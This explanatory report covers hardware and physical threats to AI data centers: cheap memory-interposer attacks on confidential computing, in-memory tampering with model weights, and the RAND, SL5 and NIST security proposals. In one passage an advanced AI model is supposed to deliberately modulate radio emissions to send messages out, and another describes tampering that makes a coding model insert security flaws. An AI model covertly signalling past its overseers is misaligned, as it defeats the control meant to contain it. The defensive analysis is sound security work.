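Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built a memory interposer, a device that sits between the processor and its memory, for less than €50. Their attack, Battering RAM, uses it to redirect the processor to parts of memory that should be off limits. According to SecurityWeek, the attack let the researchers read memory protected by Intel's SGX and broke attestation on fully updated AMD systems. It works only on DDR4, an older type of memory.

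WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, also worked on DDR4 but observed memory traffic without altering it. These server processors use deterministic encryption, so the same data in the same place always looks the same when encrypted. An eavesdropper can't read it directly but can recognize repeats, match them with known values and gradually build a dictionary. The researchers used this to attack Intel's attestation keys. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, says the two projects' interposers cost $50 to $1,000.

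Some of the same researchers then built TEE.fail, which works on the newer DDR5 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at under $1,000 with secondhand equipment, compared with about $170,000 for this kind of work in an earlier study. The team took an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated as trusted and up to date, and they only had to watch the processor sign one statement to do it. They also recovered signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, despite a feature AMD had added to hide encrypted data from the hypervisor.

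The stolen Intel key also undermined Nvidia's check. The researchers presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, then ran programs, including a front end for a language model, with no protection. Nvidia's encryption had not failed, but a GPU's attestation is of little use if the customer can't tell which computer the GPU is in.

An interposer like this would be a poor way to copy a whole model. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for these protections, which makes sixteen channels with DDR5, and the researchers' equipment could watch only one. They were able to capture a key through that channel, but they needed control of the operating system to make sure the data they wanted went there.

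That need for control also limits who can use the attack. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, relays a description of TEE.fail as an attack that takes three minutes but also requires compromising the core of the operating system. A dishonest system administrator with access to the racks might be able to carry it out, as might a cleaner working with a hacker, but a cleaner who only had three minutes alone with the hardware could not.

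### What the chip makers promised

Intel (2025) replied that its memory encryption is not designed to stop such attacks. It had described the limits in 2021, and it did not plan to issue a CVE, the public reference number for a security flaw. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue a fix for TEE.fail. Intel told the researchers that a software update could not change the encryption in existing processors.

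Intel accepted this weakness so that SGX could encrypt more memory. The earlier version for personal computers had stronger encryption but could cover only 512 megabytes. The server version covers up to a terabyte but gives less protection against an attacker with physical access to the memory.

Intel's reply fairly states what it promised. But many customers buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator, while the chip makers rely on the operator to keep attackers away from the hardware. A developer with its own guarded building can accept that, but one that rents servers still has to trust the provider's technicians.

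The same assumption affects Nvidia's protections. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of them, explains that Nvidia plans for attackers who can watch and alter traffic between the processor and the GPU. But Nvidia adopts its other assumptions from systems such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV, so a customer gets the weaker of Nvidia's guarantees and the processor maker's.

### The results of 2026

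In September 2026 a group from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google announced a cheaper attack on DDR5. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists $159 of parts per device, not counting labor or research. An attacker can install the device in minutes and carry out the rest of the attack in software. Unlike TEE.fail, it doesn't slow the memory down, so the operator has one less clue that it is there.

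The server chips also lack a guarantee that engineers call freshness, and DDRop exploits this. The processor can determine that data in memory is encrypted, but not that it is the latest version. The interposer keeps the memory from storing a new entry, and the processor, which does not detect this, then reads the old entry as if it were current. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare this to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates.

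On Intel's TDX, the researchers used old data to control which parts of memory a virtual machine could reach. They could then switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory in readable form and restore the original settings, so the victim saw no sign of tampering. They could also launch a virtual machine with a back door and give it the fingerprint of a trusted one, so that it passed attestation. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls this the first attack of its kind to tamper with a fully updated TDX system rather than only read from it.

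This weakens Intel's recommendation, made after Battering RAM, to use a stronger mode that checks whether anyone has altered the encrypted data. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, TDX's version of that mode would stop an attacker from tampering with another customer's virtual machine, but not from forging the fingerprint of the attacker's own. A developer could therefore still send its secrets to the attacker's machine.

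| Attack | Cost of device | Memory | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | DDR4 | Access to Intel SGX memory and broken AMD attestation |
| WireTap (2025) | Up to $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel attestation keys and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 | DDR5 | Forged Intel attestation and, in the default mode, another customer's memory |

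The attacks cost so little that the money hardly matters to a state or a criminal. Developing them also takes less skill than it did, because the DDRop team has published its designs and code, so the main obstacle now is getting access to the server.

A spy who can remotely control the right server may not need physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP by someone who controls the server's software but never touches the hardware. The attack diverts the processor's security data to a device the attacker controls, so important protections never start even though the checks succeed. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports using software alone to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor.

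The available fixes focus on where the hardware is, because an attestation key works on any machine. Instead of stealing a key from the target's data center, a spy could buy a similar server, extract its key in private and use it to impersonate a protected machine. Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers accept only processors on a list of known machines in secure places, or require proof of a server's location. Some blockchain services have started doing so. An AI developer should find a list practical, since it knows which servers it has bought or rented. But neither measure stops a technician who works inside the approved building.

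A lasting solution would be memory encryption that never repeats itself and can detect old data. The researchers say doing this for a terabyte of memory still needs work. Chip makers do build hardware to resist physical attack for other markets. In November 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of a chip for edge devices, which run outside data centers, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*.

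Jain and colleagues propose a cheaper measure for GPU memory: scattering the weights so that a raw copy is jumbled. They say this makes theft harder but doesn't guarantee secrecy. It doesn't protect against someone who has taken over the server's operating system, as the interposer attacks assume the attacker has done.

### Changing a model instead of stealing it

A spy might prefer to alter a model's weights rather than steal them. On October 29, 2026, the security company Eclypsium published a report on how this could happen. Garland (2026) says in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* that the company worked with Nvidia to demonstrate that tampering with a model's infrastructure could affect its reasoning without traditional security controls detecting it.

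Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, explains that software, firmware and several kinds of small controller all have some control over a model's state in memory. An attacker who controls one of them could change the model's weights in memory while it is running. The report's example is a coding model that starts choosing unsafe components or introducing one particular security flaw. Checking the model's files on the storage drive would presumably reveal nothing wrong, because only the copy in memory has changed.

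News coverage focused on chatbots. Lyngaas's *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (2026) described faulty and dangerous answers, and International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) described misinformation and bypassed safeguards. The coding example is more worrying when the attacker is a spy, because many people would see a chatbot's strange answers, while a small flaw in a customer's code could go unnoticed and give the spy a way into that customer's systems.

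This doesn't have to be a close-access attack, though the headlines about hacked hardware make it sound like one. According to Geller, the easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. An intruder who has broken in over the network can change this software without going near the server. The attack requires deep control of the machine, and physical access during shipping is one way to get it, as with the NSA's DEITYBOUNCE.

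Eclypsium sells products that look for this kind of tampering, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. Nvidia's participation makes the demonstration more credible, because Nvidia has little to gain from exaggerating the weaknesses of machines built around its chips.

### How feasible experts think it is

RAND's 2024 report lists seven ways of getting unauthorized physical access to systems. Experts helped score each from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) for each class of attacker. These are the scores for the three most capable classes:

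| Physical attack | OC3: criminal groups and insiders | OC4: standard state operations | OC5: top-priority state operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Malicious placement of portable devices | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Physical access to devices in other locations | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Evasion of physical access control systems | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Penetration of physical hardware security | 1 | 2 | 3 |
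| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The scores estimate how likely a single operation is to succeed, accounting for whether the attacker would be willing to try it. RAND counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps have to follow. The scores assume the victim is an average technology company with only basic security, so a well-guarded data center should do better than the table suggests. For attacks aimed at a particular defense, such as a door lock, the experts assumed the victim had that defense.

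Each OC3 score describes whichever member of the class is best at that attack. This is probably why OC3 scores 3 for direct access to sensitive systems but only 1 for getting past access controls. An insider with a badge can reach the systems without having to defeat the controls.

RAND's low scores for penetrating hardware security now look doubtful. They were published more than a year before TEE.fail, when people still thought memory interposers were expensive. If confidential computing counts as hardware security, a skilled hobbyist can defeat some of it for under $1,000. A real operation would also have to reach the server and control its software, so its odds of success are lower than that price suggests. Even so, a score of 1 for a criminal group with $1 million seems too low.

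Spies can also reach a machine through the services and equipment an organization uses, or by bribing or otherwise winning over staff. In the copy of the table published by RAND, the first route scores 4, 5 and 5 for the same three classes, and the second scores 4, 4 and 5. No physical attack scores higher than either for any of these classes. The experts therefore seem to think a spy is more likely to get in through a supplier or an employee than by breaking in.

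### Deliveries, repairs and shared buildings

By one estimate, thieves have stolen more than $100 million worth of AI equipment in transit since June 2026. New servers contain no model weights, and the thieves presumably want to sell the chips. But the thefts show that outsiders can find out which trucks carry AI hardware and get at the cargo. A state could use the same information to intercept shipments and tamper with the hardware.

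A buyer who would notice a missing truck may not notice an altered server. The DDRop paper suggests that someone could plant an interposer, or swap in a modified memory module, while a server is being shipped or set up. If stolen equipment turns up again, through the police or a reseller, it is safest to treat it as compromised.

Parts fail constantly in a large data center once the servers are running, so nobody will wonder why a technician is replacing a memory module. An interposer attack requires one short visit with the server open, which a repair provides. The technician may work for the developer, the cloud company, the manufacturer or a contractor hired by any of them, and the developer may have vetted only its own employees. Equipment sent away for repair or disposal, particularly drives, is also a risk.

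Many AI companies also share their buildings with other customers. Jain and colleagues note that developers rent GPUs from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and that customers in the same data center may share networks, racks and sometimes servers. Shared buildings are one reason to take seriously the claim in the title of a September 2026 article in the national security publication Lawfare, *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*. A front company could rent space in the same building as an AI developer. Its staff would then have a good reason to be inside with tools and electronic equipment, as the AIVD's engineer had at Natanz.

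In a well-run building, locked cages and cameras still protect each customer's servers from the others. A tenant's badge would let a spy study the guards' routine, listen for stray signals or befriend a technician, but not open another customer's server. The operator's staff are the greater risk because they can open those servers.

The government of the country where the data center stands could order the operator to cooperate and keep quiet. That would give it both the open server and the control of the server's software that the attacks require. De Meulemeester and colleagues include access "compelled by law enforcement" among the ways an attacker could reach a server. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to secure weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power in this way.

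Neither RAND nor the teams behind the memory attacks report that anyone has found a state's implant in an AI data center. The closest public claim is Bloomberg's disputed Supermicro story, which was not about AI. Perhaps no state has tried, since hacking and recruiting insiders are often easier and large AI data centers are fairly new. But security teams could also have missed an implant, as they missed the typewriter bugs in Moscow for years. Finding an interposer requires opening the server and looking under the memory modules, which a developer that rents its servers usually can't do.

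## Proposed protections for AI data centers

The most detailed public advice on protecting AI data centers from states builds on benchmarks that RAND published in 2024. RAND interviewed about thirty experts, then listed the measures an AI company would probably need, at a minimum, to reach each of its five security levels. The lists are guidance for security teams, and nobody enforces them.

### Physical security at RAND's levels

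SL1 requires little more than the guarded data centers of an ordinary cloud provider. Each higher level includes everything in the levels below it and adds stricter physical measures.

| Level | People | Equipment | Signals and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Guards, entry for authorized people only, a log of visitors | Security reviews of suppliers | Encryption of weights in storage and on public networks |
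| SL3 | At least two locked entrances or checkpoints, hourly sweeps for intruders | Monthly sweeps for unauthorized devices | Software that makes the weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | No entry for one person, or even two, without further approval | A ban on phones, laptops and USB sticks, audited hardware, confidential computing | Basic TEMPEST protection, a hardware cap on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Several armed guards, nobody ever alone with the machines | Weekly inspections, suppliers that national security agencies trust | Complete isolation, advanced protection against side channels |

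A monthly sweep should find a strange box attached to a network cable, but it is less likely to find a well-hidden implant, as years of failed searches at the embassy in Moscow showed. It also does little to stop a spy who can install an interposer, steal an attestation key and remove the device the same day. Even SL5's weekly inspections, in which staff look for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables, could miss that. The rule that nobody works alone is a better defense against such a spy, as it would have been against the CIA's embassy burglars.

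RAND begins to address eavesdropping from outside at SL4. Machines that hold weights need their own room, out of sight of windows and away from thin walls shared with outsiders, so a company that rents racks in a shared hall can't reach SL4. Staff also remove cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi parts from the machines and can seal the USB ports with glue. SL5 adds full TEMPEST protection.

The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step. RAND specified that it had to withstand physical attack, which GPU versions did not do in 2024. Cheap interposers have since defeated the processor protections that GPUs rely on. An AI company using mainstream chips therefore still can't fully meet this part of SL4, although RAND requires confidential computing only "when available."

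SL4 also caps how much data can leave, using hardware such as cables with limited bandwidth. RAND suggests a yearly limit of about 5% of the size of the weights, so a full copy would take twenty years. But a compressed or partial copy can still work well, so RAND advises companies to assume that a model's useful size is at most a tenth of its full size. If a company based the limit on the full size instead, a useful copy could leave in two years.

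SL5 limits the data leaving an isolated network to 50 gigabytes a month. A model with a trillion weights, compressed to four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes, so a thief who used the whole allowance could steal it in ten months. To prevent this, SL5 relies on several people reviewing everything that leaves.

### What has changed since RAND called SL5 impossible

In 2024 RAND judged that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The hardest part was letting people use the model. A company can lock a model in an isolated room, but its customers want to reach it over the internet. RAND did not think off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

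RAND suggested a sealed device that would store the weights and run the model but have no way to output the weights. Hardware security modules already do something similar for encryption keys. RAND knew of no such device for AI. Its specification also needed work, because it called for a case that met level 6 of the US standard FIPS 140-3, which has only four levels.

The device still doesn't seem to exist. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, describes hardware-enforced protection of weights as something that could one day allow AI in places where confidential computing isn't secure enough. Meanwhile, a task force has drafted a standard for SL5, and RAND has designed a data center that avoids much of the problem by limiting what the data center does.

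### Red Zones and the rules for secret rooms

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out what a company would need to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project whose members come from AI companies, government and data center operators. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though neither they nor their companies necessarily endorse all of it. The task force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, so version 0.1 concentrates on measures that take years to prepare.

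The standard divides a site into Red Zones, where staff may store or process protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. The protected network has no connection to the outside world. It contains Weight Enclaves, which are more tightly isolated areas for the machines that work directly with model weights. Each enclave must fit within one facility.

Thiergart and colleagues borrow from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) for the construction of Red Zones. The directive and its technical standards govern the rooms where the US government handles its most sensitive intelligence, called sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that muffles speech. Windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them, in which case they must stay shut and block radio and light. Openings for air, power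 and fire suppression must not leave gaps in the barrier.

Everyone enters through a mantrap, a small space between two doors that can't both be open at once. Sensors detect anyone following close behind, cover the entrances, and pick up movement inside. Under ICD 705, guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the secrets are in approved locked containers, or within five minutes if they are not. A running AI server presumably falls under the five-minute rule. A response that fast might have stopped Douglas Groat, the CIA's lock picker, before he opened the embassy safe. It might not stop someone from installing an interposer, but the guards would know to search the machines.

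The rules against stray signals are stricter than those for an ordinary secure room. Red Zones need radio shielding and equipment that smooths the power supply, and wireless devices are forbidden. In a Weight Enclave, racks that process protected models also need shielded enclosures. These must weaken signals between 1 kHz and 10 GHz by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. That range includes the GPU clock signal in the *Kraken* experiment.

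Another reason to shield the racks, according to Thiergart and colleagues, is that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its machine's radio emissions to send messages out. Cables that carry an enclave's traffic outside the Red Zone must run through hardened conduits with alarms, even if the traffic is encrypted. An ordinary SCIF needs such conduits only for unencrypted traffic.

The draft doesn't require a company to adopt all of ICD 705. A company can choose a smaller set of rules if it only wants to prevent the theft of weights and encryption keys, or a larger set if it also wants to prevent sabotage and the theft of training methods. This makes sense for soundproofing, for example, because a trillion weights are too many to leak through conversation.

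### Who may enter

The standard sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including repair technicians and staff one level down, needs an escort from the highest level throughout the visit, and someone has to log what they do. Important operations on protected models, or on the keys that protect them, need approval from two people.

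These rules would take a lot of staff, because every repair by an outside technician would occupy at least one of the company's most trusted employees. Hardware in a large AI data center fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026).

Taken literally, the rule is even more demanding for researchers, because any office from which people use the protected network must also be a Red Zone. A researcher without top-level clearance would therefore need an escort at their own desk. A later version will probably have to relax this requirement or give many more people top-level clearance, which would weaken the protection.

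All staff fill in a disclosure form modeled on the one for US government clearances. For the two highest levels, the company also interviews employees and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. People in sensitive jobs have to report foreign contacts and travel.

A company can't search intelligence files, and Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited." An employer with access only to ordinary records might well have believed the Brazilian cover identity of the GRU officer Sergey Cherkasov. The draft's main open questions include whether SL5 needs government help with vetting, how to screen foreign citizens to the same standard, and how much employee monitoring privacy laws in California and Illinois allow.

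The government's methods may not suit the industry either. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) argued that US clearances take too long and that AI companies can't replace their many foreign engineers. She also thought that strictly dividing information between teams would reduce productivity too much, and that few leading engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data center.

### Checking the hardware

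For suppliers, the SL5 Standard mostly relies on existing NIST guidance. A company keeps a list of its suppliers, assesses them continuously, and makes them pass its security requirements on to their subcontractors. It buys from several sources where it can. Links between sites need at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw or back door in one doesn't expose the traffic.

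Staff should physically inspect critical parts before first use and periodically afterward, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. This resembles the two-month search that exposed the bugged Moscow typewriters, but on a much larger scale. Large AI clusters have hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

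The standard also requires companies to test a sample of AI chips to check that the security features work. Sampling can reveal a fault shared by every chip of a certain model, but it would probably miss a single server that a spy service altered in transit. A company that checked one server in twenty would have a 95% chance of missing it. The physical inspections therefore need to cover far more than a sample, at least for equipment bound for the Weight Enclaves.

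Chips need protection against tampering wherever they hold unencrypted data, and some designs might erase secrets when they detect an attack. Thiergart and colleagues note that current products, including Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, don't yet meet all the standard's requirements.

Buyers can't reliably find a back door added during manufacturing, however much they inspect the hardware. The draft expects chip makers to guard against this during design and production. A US government program certifies trusted chip factories, but private companies can't use it unless they are working for the government.

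### What the draft leaves undecided

The proposal leaves open which TEMPEST zone to assign to Red Zones. The zone reflects how much distance and walls already weaken a signal before it reaches a place where a spy could be, so it affects how much shielding the equipment needs. A remote site with a wide fence might need less shielding than a building on a city street. The proposal also leaves open whether racks need the full 100 decibels, and whether a Weight Enclave should have its own rack, room or building.

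It is also unclear how far Red Zones can share power, cooling and fire suppression. Shared power lines and water pipes might carry signals out of a shielded area. Shared systems also give a saboteur one target instead of several, and they give maintenance workers a reason to visit all the zones. But separating the systems completely could mean duplicating some of the site's most expensive equipment.

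In the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies that a site is secure. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may give less assurance than government approval. It also creates a conflict of interest, because the person who would have to delay a valuable new data center works for the company that wants to open it.

Some of this work has progressed since the draft. NIST's (2026) program for a July 2026 workshop lists a talk on "AI705," a version of ICD 705 adapted to AI data centers, by Luis Cosio of the task force. It also lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on a government framework for AI data center security.

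### RAND's design for running a finished model

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes SL5 buildings for inference (running a model after it has been trained). It concludes that such buildings "can be implemented today using proven technologies." The new design has a narrower purpose than the 2024 judgment covered, so this conclusion does not reverse that judgment.

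The proposed design divides the data center into separate parts and connects them through data diodes, devices that physically allow data to travel in only one direction. A hacker can't send the model's weights out through a diode that only lets requests in. The model's answers still have to leave somehow, so the design also needs strict rules for what may cross between the parts. RAND wants engineers to verify these rules mathematically. Such a proof can rule out mistakes in a design, but it can't show that a factory built the chip as designed or that nobody has attached a probe.

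In March, Steve Comer of RAND and the consultant William Young presented similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026): fixed software, no networking, few people on site and strict limits on what can physically enter. Users have to accept delays and interruptions. Comer and Young compare the data center to a factory, and they see limited benefit in adding controls to a general-purpose data center.

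This approach removes many of the opportunities that spies used in earlier cases. Because the software is fixed, engineers carry in fewer updates, the route used at Natanz, and a smaller on-site staff gives spies fewer people to recruit. However, parts will still fail, and somebody will have to replace them or the data center will gradually lose capacity.

Few customers could use this design. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and trials, and accepts that its limits make it unsuitable for general use. It wouldn't suit a public chatbot or a coding assistant that needs to search the web.

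The design also protects only models that have finished training. A spy could steal the weights earlier, from the less secure data center where the company trained them. The company would need SL5 protection there too, but training requires frequent software changes and large amounts of new data. Finally, RAND calls for detailed design work and prototypes, so "today" refers to when construction could begin.

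### NIST's draft and its missing walls

The US government's AI Action Plan calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. As a first step, NIST published the draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, in July 2026. It compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and looks for threats that the older guidance doesn't cover.

The draft is strongest on the computing environment. It warns about tampering with firmware and with the management controllers that featured in the Supermicro story. It also describes a trust problem in shared data centers, where customers, model owners and operators each have something to protect from the others.

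But Guo and Tomlinson leave the site's perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to a separate project. The draft discusses hardware tampering and disloyal insiders as threats but doesn't propose physical defenses against them, so an operator could follow it fully and still leave the building open to intruders.

The draft's account of confidential computing is also too optimistic. It describes the technology as isolating data even from a data center's operators, but the TEE.fail attack had already shown how an operator could bypass that isolation.

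| Proposal | What it covers | What it leaves out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 benchmarks | Theft of weights, at five levels | Sabotage and theft of training methods | Guidance |
| Thiergart and colleagues | SL5 measures that take years to prepare | Many ordinary controls, left to later versions | Draft, version 0.1 |
| RAND, 2026 design | Running a trained model at SL5 | Training and most commercial uses | Ready for detailed design |
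| Guo and Tomlinson | The computing environment | Building, power, cooling, supply chain and staff | Public draft |

### Why some of it has to come first

An operator can hire guards or ban phones within weeks. Adding a continuous radio shield to a finished data center is much harder, because pipes, ducts and cables already pass through the walls. Racks with their own shielding may also need different cooling and more space. IAPS concludes that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the beginning, and that some cannot be added later.

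Chips take even longer. Their designers have to include features such as tamper protection before they send the design to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues say these features take years to develop, so a buyer who waits until the chip is finished will be too late to have them added. They list the availability of suitable chips as another open question. If the chips are late, even a perfectly built Red Zone will contain hardware that a spy with an interposer can attack.

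The task force's promise of a six-month switch depends on this early work. A company could change its staffing and software in that time, but only if it already had the right buildings and chips. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the project's parent organization, the Institute for Security and Technology, predicts that on the current path, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. The standard notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

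Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers. IAPS expects energy shortages and permit rules to push many of them outside the West, where it considers them especially vulnerable. It also argues that companies will spend too little on security, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on the rest of society. A government that wants secure data centers has more influence before they are built, when it can attach conditions to permits, chip exports or contracts.

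IAPS recommends moving supply chains for important components out of China, but this could cause delays too. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, China makes most of the world's generators, transformers and other critical data center parts. The report TIME describes predicts that China will slow deliveries to keep more for itself. That is a guess about future policy, but it is a good reason to find other suppliers before a project needs them.

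Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate what their measures would cost. The clearest drawbacks are that work becomes slower and less convenient. All code has to be tested and approved before it can be used in a Weight Enclave, so researchers can't try out a quick change on the weights, though they can still run experiments elsewhere on the protected network.

The proposed protections would most disrupt training across several sites. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cables so that they can train one model together almost in real time. The SL5 Standard forbids direct network links between Weight Enclaves and requires large transfers to travel on encrypted drives. It suggests that sites might exchange updates this way once a day, but acknowledges that the rule may make such training impossible, and it asks for evidence on whether encrypted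 long-distance links could be safe enough. A company that already trains across several states would find the ban on direct links one of the hardest rules to accept.

### Too much or not enough

The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop any attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If either group is right, much of the money spent on SL5 is wasted.

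The case for stopping at SL3 is that the weights are unusually easy to defend. IAPS points out that they are too large to memorize and hard to move unnoticed. Good software controls may therefore provide most of the protection. But SL3 has no general ban on phones and no protection against stray signals, and it allows an authorized person to be alone with the machines. A state that recruited one technician could therefore make substantial progress toward stealing the weights.

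IAPS reports that foreign spies frequently get into even high-security government systems, but defenses that sometimes fail can still make a difference. The air gap at Natanz, for example, failed but made the attackers' job much harder.

The leading cyber powers can mount only a handful of OC5 operations, far fewer than at OC4. A company that could defeat most OC4 operations would force a rival to use one of its few top-priority operations, which might still fail. This is a good argument for SL4, even if nothing stops OC5 operations, but a weaker one for the most expensive parts of SL5. Their value depends on how often they would defeat an OC5 attack, and nobody outside the intelligence services has much evidence about that.

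The experts also disagreed about particular measures, especially those that would slow down research. Some insisted that a company must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Caps on outgoing data caused a "heated debate." Supporters thought the caps could prevent theft with little inconvenience, while critics thought they would severely harm legitimate work without stopping a thief. Whether a cap is practical probably depends on the use, because a model that sends short text replies needs far less bandwidth than one that produces video.

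### What companies do now

AI companies don't publish their security levels. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading ones were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. She thought a few might have begun some SL4 measures and that others were much further behind. This was one person's impression and is now a year and a half old, but she works closely with the companies' security teams. A 2026 RAND study on protecting training methods says only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at its lower levels.

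Anthropic has said more than most AI companies about the attackers it prepares for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its policy for the ASL-3 security standard, which covers criminals, corporate spies, the company's own employees and state programs that attack many targets with known techniques. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later to stop states from stealing model weights. By Anthropic's description, ASL-3 was not designed for targeted operations that send people to a building or alter a shipment.

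Companies have also explored confidential computing. Anthropic and Irregular, a security company whose chief executive helped write RAND's 2024 report, published a white paper on using it to run models. The paper shows that Anthropic is interested in the technology, but not that its main data centers use it.

Protection against stray signals seems to be rare. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used security standards with the needs of AI training and found that the standards seldom recommend enough of this protection outside classified sites. Operators therefore have to treat an AI data center like any other or invent their own rules. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side channels, but says secret chip designs make this hard for outsiders to test.

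Protections at a data center help only if the model weights stay inside it. Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers at AI companies still sometimes kept weights on their laptops, though she expected this to become less common.

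## Protecting AI developers' offices, travelers and homes

Even if a company kept its model weights off laptops, a spy could still find valuable information in its offices. Researchers discuss new training methods aloud, draw them on whiteboards and leave them open on screens. Their laptops can log in to systems that outsiders can't reach. Researchers also carry much of the company's knowledge in their heads, and a spy can start a conversation with them at a conference or visit them at home.

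RAND uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, improvements in these techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who learns a training method can use it for every later model, whereas copying weights yields only one model. But using the method requires chips, data and skilled engineers, so it is most useful to a rival that already has them.

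### RAND's list of threats and defenses

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal these ideas, 38 from RAND's earlier work on model weights and six new ones. Four of the new ones need little or no hacking: spying from outside the building, hiding a camera or microphone inside, reading over someone's shoulder, and drawing secrets out of someone in friendly conversation. The other two involve former employees, who take their knowledge with them, and poisoned training data that makes a model leak secrets.

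Reading over someone's shoulder is an effective way to steal information. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, friendly hackers captured sensitive information by sight in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. Still, the 20 experts RAND consulted worried most about methods that target people, such as bribery, seduction and casual talk.

RAND's five levels for protecting insights work like its levels for weights, but a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas. These are the measures that matter most for offices and travel:

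| Level | Office | Devices | Staff, travel and homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No special measures | Software that detects intrusions | Secrecy agreements that cover research ideas |
| 2 | Sharing only with teams that need the information | Encrypted disks, secure disposal | Security training, exit procedures |
| 3 | Clear desks, no view in through windows | Company devices only, no USB drives, periodic inspections | Background checks, spot checks |
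| 4 | Soundproof rooms, radio shielding, no Wi-Fi | No outside devices in secure areas | Travel approval, remote work only from approved fixed sites |
| 5 | Rooms built to government standards for secret intelligence | Separate suppliers for the most sensitive teams | No remote work, travel limits, possibly housing on site |

RAND recommends most defenses against eavesdropping only from level 4 up, presumably because it thinks of eavesdropping as something states do. But some of these defenses are cheap enough that a company shouldn't wait until level 4 to adopt them. Window blinds, for example, cost very little, and a criminal can read a whiteboard from across the street as easily as a spy can.

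### The keyloggers at Sumitomo Mitsui

In 2004 a gang tried to steal £229 million from the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui, a Japanese bank, after using keyloggers to record what its staff typed. Accounts of the case, including RAND's, usually say that people posing as cleaners planted the keyloggers. This seems to come from an early news report, *Mission Impossible at the Sumitomo Bank* (Warren and Streeter, 2005), which relayed a claim that some of the cleaning staff had attached hardware bugs to the backs of computers.

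Marc Kirby, the detective who led the investigation, later gave a different account in iTnews' *Foiling a thoroughly modern bank heist*. He said a security guard named Kevin O'Donoghue let in two hackers, who installed keylogging software, and that no one posed as a cleaner. Kirby's version is much more reliable, because the guard and both hackers admitted conspiracy to steal.

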